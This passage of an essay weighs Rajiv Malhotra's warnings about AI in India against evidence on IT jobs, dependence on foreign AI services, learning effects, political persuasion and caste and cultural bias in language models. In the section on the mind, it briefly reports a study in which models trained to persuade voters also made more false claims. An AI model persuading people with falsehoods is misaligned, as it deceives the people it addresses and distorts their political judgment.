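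These figures measure how widely AI is used, not who has gained from it, and a company can count as an adopter after buying a single foreign service. Malhotra would say that a digital colony begins with wide use of other people's products. Supporters of adoption can answer that countries grew rich using electricity and computers they did not invent. That argument is strongest when buyers can choose among several suppliers, and weaker when one supplier or foreign government can cut off the service.

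### Sovereign AI without the metaphysics

Some officials came to share the worry about dependence after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that it said had cost little to train. According to George Mason University's account of Indian policy, the government raised the IndiaAI Mission's annual budget within weeks from about $66 million to nearly $240 million, and policymakers began to discuss homegrown models. Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony* quotes Amitabh Kant, who ran NITI Aayog when it published the 2018 strategy, as telling an audience, "We cannot be colonies of the USA and China." In the same remarks, he said that the race would go to whoever made AI widely available, not to whoever built the most expensive model.

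Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, makes the fullest case for India owning its AI. At the February 2026 summit he argued that AI affects so much of life that a country must understand it from the foundations up or "become a digital colony". Republic World's *India Must Develop Sovereign AI to Avoid 'Digital Colony' Risk* reports that he cited as a precedent the India Stack, the public systems for digital identity and payments that Indians built when much of the available technology was proprietary. Sarvam trains its models from scratch, without relying on foreign ones. Raghavan said that they are small and beat global rivals in Indian languages, which matters in a country where, he said, speech changes every fifty kilometres.

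Raghavan repeated the warning at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026. He said Indians are proud of being the largest users of ChatGPT, but each question sends data abroad, where it improves a model that Indians then pay to use. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence", he said, just as colonial India exported cotton and imported cloth. Raghavan has a commercial interest in the warning because his company, Sarvam, sells access to its own models. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), which reported his remarks, mentions that Sarvam had opened a service that sells access to foreign models alongside its own, on computers in India.

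His loop of exported data and imported products is very close to Malhotra's, but neither report of his speeches mentions Malhotra, and others had also used the idea. Suri (2022), in *The Great Tech Game*, asks whether "digital colonialism" is inevitable. The Firstpost opinion article *Beyond data India must aim for AI sovereignty* warns of "economic subjugation" and calls for India to have complete control over how AI is developed and used. Nothing in these works shows that the phrase "digital colonialism" spread from Malhotra's book.

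Raghavan and Malhotra differ more over what an Indian AI should contain. Malhotra wants his Vedic grand narrative, while Raghavan wants systems that understand Tamil or Bhojpuri speech. A Muslim or atheist Indian could accept Raghavan's programme without accepting anyone's account of the self. The programme also avoids the objection in *Manushi*, since nobody has to choose a version of dharma to install. But Indian ownership of the model does not determine how an Indian government or company would use it.

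### Domination within India

A third group of Indian critics starts from that point. The philosopher of science Meera Nanda does not discuss Malhotra's AI book, but *India's Conservative Revolution* (2025) names him as one of the writers who have used talk of decolonization to serve Hindu nationalism. In her account, left-wing scholars argued for decades that reason, secularism and universal rights were European ideas forced on India. She argues that this weakened the grounds for criticising caste or religious authority, and that Hindu nationalists then used the same arguments to put their own tradition beyond criticism. She describes a speaker at a 2017 conference on decolonizing the Indian mind who looked forward to "the colonization of the West by a Hindu metanarrative".

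Nanda accuses Malhotra of a double standard in welcoming scepticism about Western universal claims while treating the truths of dharma as eternal. She also calls him better known for harassing scholars than for scholarship. Malhotra's usual complaint about the "nationalist" label does not answer the charge of a double standard, which applies directly to his plan for an Indian AI. But Nanda's argument does not refute his economic claims. Whether American companies profit from Indian data without paying for them does not depend on whether Hindu nationalists complain about it.

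*AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes how Indian institutions already use AI. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group based in Washington, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights organisation, published it days before the Delhi summit. About a week before the summit opened, the Assam branch of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party posted an AI-generated video, titled "No Mercy", of the state's chief minister shooting at two visibly Muslim men. The party deleted the video after widespread criticism.

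Another case bears more directly on the argument for sovereignty. The government of Maharashtra is working with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay on a tool that analyses speech to identify suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. The state's chief minister put its accuracy at 60 per cent and promised 100 per cent within months. Linguists doubt that such a tool can work, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. It is most likely to harm Indian citizens who are Bengali-speaking Muslims or poor migrant workers, and Indian ownership of the tool does not protect them.

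The two organisations also challenge the case for spreading AI through public services. They cite the Right to Food campaign, which documented deaths from starvation after Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, failed to recognise people and they lost their food rations. The government now wants to build AI into Aadhaar, among other systems. The organisations cite research on automated diagnosis in Indian hospitals, where developers collected training data from poor patients during treatment, with consent that was neither informed nor free. Officials hope to make India the "use case capital" of the world, which the organisations warn could turn the poor into test subjects for Indian start-ups as well as foreign companies. In its AI guidelines of November 2025, the government decided against a separate AI law and proposed no independent oversight of its own systems.

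Their report surveys the harms of AI without weighing them against the benefits, so it cannot show that India would be better off with less AI. But it gives evidence that poor or Muslim Indians have reasons to fear misuse of AI within India as well as dependence on other countries. These critics share some of Malhotra's distrust of foreign companies. Apar Gupta, the Internet Freedom Foundation's founding director, complained to DW that the summit "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments".

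They share his complaint that foreign models misunderstand India, but for nearly the opposite reason. He worries that the models will confuse caste with race. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and its partner cite tests in which OpenAI's video generator, asked for "dalit jobs", produced dark-skinned men cleaning manholes and collecting rubbish. In another study, most of the models tested produced more harmful speech in conversations about caste than in those about race. Developers may have paid less attention to prejudices less familiar in the West. Correcting that would take Indian knowledge, as Malhotra says, but this would have to include Dalits' knowledge of caste as well as Sanskrit texts on the subject.

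## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

Readers can now compare several of Malhotra's forecasts with what has happened. The evidence is weakest on questions about the mind and strongest on jobs, because India's large software companies report their headcount every quarter.

### Jobs

Malhotra expected AI to destroy Indian jobs faster than new ones appeared, but the software industry has not shrunk so far. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, the trade association Nasscom expected the industry to add 135,000 jobs that fiscal year, for a total of 5.95 million. But Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said that companies were hiring far fewer people from campuses.

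The five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) says this increase overstates the recovery, because the 2025 figure was low mainly due to a decision that year by Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of the five, to lay off nearly 20,000 people. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, expects the five companies, which together employ more than a million people, to add fewer than 40,000 over the full year. That would be the lowest figure in a decade.

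New graduates account for most of the increase. Most of the losses are among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where employers are not replacing everyone they lay off. The number of specialised jobs in AI and cybersecurity is growing by about 16 per cent a year, but the people who lose routine work may lack the skills for them. Malhotra feared this kind of mismatch, though these workers are more likely to be in their thirties than their fifties.

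Foreign companies' own offices in India, which do technology and back-office work for their parent companies, have also cut back on hiring beginners. In Business Standard's *Freshers lose ground as shorter job tenures gain traction in India* (2026), the staffing company Quess Corp says new graduates made up 15 per cent of these offices' hiring in 2025, down from 28 per cent in 2024. Business Today's *AI changes the GCC playbook in India* (2026) reports that the offices could cut up to 30,000 roles, even as parent companies give their Indian teams more responsibility for important technology.

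It is hard to tell how much of this AI has caused. Vasu points out that headcount and revenue are both growing by only a few per cent a year, which suggests that companies are hiring slowly because they have little new work. Nasscom, however, finds that revenue no longer depends so closely on headcount and that AI is narrowing the advantage of cheap labour, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). Weak demand may also be partly an effect of AI. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients now want steep price cuts and prefer to pay for results instead of hours. A client who expects AI to shorten a project will offer less for it, and this will appear in the supplier's accounts as poor sales.

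*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) tries to separate the two causes by comparing 13 listed Indian companies between 2010 and 2025. After 2022, annual net hiring fell from 8.3 to 3.1 per cent at the companies whose work AI could most easily do, but stayed near 7.7 per cent at less exposed engineering companies. The estimate is not statistically significant for the full sample, but it is when the author uses only the better data. The engineering companies also serve different clients, so a slump among banks, for example, could produce a similar gap.

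The World Bank (2025) studied job advertisements from across South Asia and found that, after ChatGPT's release, listings in the occupations AI could most easily replace fell by about 20 per cent relative to other occupations. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports a 24 per cent fall in demand for call-centre agents relative to machine operators. Listings for lawyers and teachers, whose work AI can assist but not easily take over, held up as well as those for less exposed jobs. This makes a general slump in office hiring a less likely explanation, but advertisements show vacancies, not how many people are in work.

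Employers often attribute reduced hiring to AI. For *AI and Jobs*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 651 respondents at Indian technology firms, with support from OpenAI. About 65 per cent said they were hiring fewer people since adopting AI, and 24 per cent said they were hiring more. Entry-level employment had fallen at 55 per cent of firms, while more firms reported growth in mid-level employment than a decline. Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI mostly assists skilled workers. But they asked only about the direction of change, so a firm that hired two fewer people counts as much as one that hired 2,000 fewer.

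Call-centre figures are more worrying, although the best ones are global. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that headcount is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters. In middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who change jobs move into better-paid technical or client-support work. Half move to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

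Official data for the whole Indian workforce show quite a different pattern. Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *India's Jobs in Transition*, found from the government's labour force survey that India added about 104 million jobs between 2018 and 2025. Around 40 million were in farming, nearly all of them self-employment, which usually pays badly. Outside farming, the occupations most exposed to AI slightly increased their share of the workforce, manual jobs grew much faster, and jobs in between hardly grew. Companies could not yet use generative AI widely for most of this period, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI will do next.

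Malhotra also expected India to fare worse than richer countries. The evidence suggests the opposite for the near future, because most Indians do manual work. Business Today (2026) cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 per cent in rich ones. The greater danger is to India's educated middle class, who could lose out while exports grow. India's software exports have risen from 3.3 per cent of national output before the pandemic to 5.2 per cent, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). The World Bank (2026) finds that AI adoption in outsourcing came with a surge in exports, but also with job losses among younger, fairly skilled workers.

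Malhotra's "population tsunami" is out of date as a claim about births. India's official Sample Registration System put fertility at 1.9 children per woman in 2023, ranging from 2.8 in Bihar to 1.2 in Delhi. A stable population needs about 2.1. The population will still grow for decades because so many Indians are young, and everyone who will look for a first job in the next fifteen years has already been born. Malhotra's worry about finding work for them is still valid, but the birth figures don't support the idea that each later generation will be larger.

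The best evidence for settling this dispute would be payroll records that track workers after a layoff. Researchers could compare workers laid off by employers that adopted AI with similar workers laid off by employers that simply lost clients, and see who found work again and at what wage.

### Dependence on foreign AI

Malhotra's phrase "digital colony" combines several kinds of dependence. India's position looks different depending on whether one asks who can switch off a service, who keeps the profit, or whose law applies.

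Foreign companies can switch off many of the digital services India uses. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Amit Shukla, an official at India's foreign ministry who was speaking personally, warned in May 2026 that AI models on foreign clouds carry the same risk. He also predicts in ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026) that companies will stop giving away models that cost billions to build. Firms could still run open models they had already downloaded, though these would slowly become outdated, while firms that rent models could lose access overnight.

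The IndiaAI Mission reduces this risk by making computing available inside the country. Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at the statistics ministry, said in Singh and Garg's *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (2026) that the mission had nearly 40,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, for researchers and start-ups to share. The government's target is 100,000. The American company xAI was already running about 200,000 at a single site in 2025. India buys these chips from American designers, so the American government could restrict future sales. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped sales, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Chips already in Indian data centres would keep working, so they are much safer than a rented service.

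Profit is harder to trace because American companies have been giving their assistants away. In 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its ChatGPT Go plan, Google gave customers of Reliance Jio 18 months of its paid Gemini plan, and Perplexity made a similar offer through the telecoms company Airtel. In return for a useful service, the companies get data and users who are in the habit of using their products. OpenAI may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. The first free ChatGPT subscriptions were due to run out in November 2026, and the number of people who then pay will be a good measure of how dependent users have become.

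India also earns money from AI, but often as wages. At the meeting ThePrint covered, Ashok Chandak, who heads India's electronics and semiconductor association, said that Indian engineers staff the design centres of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Those companies own the resulting designs. This is close to Malhotra's comparison with labourers who own no part of the building they build.

India has more legal power than a colony would. Its 2023 data protection act covers foreign companies that serve people in India, although the rules of November 2025 gave them 18 months to meet the main duties. Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) describes new rules that make platforms remove AI-generated misinformation within three hours. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Sandeep Shukla, director of a technology institute in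 Hyderabad, estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of Indian government data is stored on international servers.

Malhotra's estimate that India is at least a decade behind China fits chip manufacturing much better than it fits model building. In February 2026 Sarvam released a language model with 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It trained the model on chips subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, said the model beat DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was a year old and about six times larger, on most benchmarks. On that comparison, Indian developers are perhaps one or two years behind in building models. In chip manufacturing, the plant that Tata is building at Dholera, in Gujarat, will make chips with features of 28 nanometres and larger, a size that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC reached in 2015.

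India would learn more from a practical test than from another ranking. The government could ask a bank, a hospital and a ministry to work for a week without foreign AI models or cloud services, and record what stopped working.

### AI and the mind

Experiments support something narrower than Malhotra's claim about moronization: students often learn less when AI does the work for them.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those with no AI. On an exam without the chatbot, the same pupils did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

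Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested memory more directly in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing, but this may only be because they were doing less of the work. The sample is too small to support claims about lasting damage.

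Trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave mixed results. Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. The strongest students gained most. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away* (2026), studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee and found small gains from Khan Academy's learning platform, whether or not it included the AI tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

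The tutors, students and measures all differed, so the trials cannot show why their results differed. One plausible reason is that a teacher was present in Sierra Leone, which fits the Turkish finding that the design of the help matters. None of this shows a general decline in human intelligence. To test for one, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users of AI for years and measure what they could do without it, ideally after assigning access at random.

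Malhotra's larger fear is that companies will use what they know about people to control them. One of his examples is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The British Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, finished investigating the company in October 2020, shortly before the book came out. She found that it mostly used common methods and that its own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. She also found that it had not worked on Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, apart from some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party. The affair is good evidence that companies can take personal data without proper consent, but it does little to show that they can use the data to steer voters.

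Later research gives more reason to worry about persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models also made more false claims. Malhotra expected power to come from intimate knowledge of each user, but a fluent model with plenty of arguments may be able to persuade people while knowing very little about them.

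### Cultural bias

Malhotra is largely right that AI leans towards Western standards, at least on general values. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries. By default, the models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a newer model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's views in most cases, so developers can correct part of the bias without a new model.

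Tests about life within India show a different bias. Agrima Seth and colleagues, in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as Indian weddings. Hindus and privileged castes appeared far more often than their share of the population would justify, and prompts that asked for more variety helped only a little. This counts against Malhotra's expectation that Western models will slight Hindus, but it does not refute his complaint about colonial scholarship, since a model can mention Hindus often and still explain their traditions badly.

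MIT Technology Review found a cruder problem, caste stereotyping, when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. Reporters gave the model 105 sentences, each with a blank to fill with either "Brahmin", the priestly caste, or "Dalit". It chose the stereotypical answer in about three quarters of them, linking Brahmins with learning and Dalits with sewage work. These prejudices are old in India, so training on more Indian data would not remove them from the model and could make them worse.

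The next step is to run the same tests on Sarvam's models, in Hindi and Tamil as well as English, with Dalit, Muslim and upper-caste Hindu readers judging the answers separately. If an Indian model did better on questions about dharma but no better on caste, Malhotra would be right about the Western tilt but wrong to treat Indian ownership as the solution.
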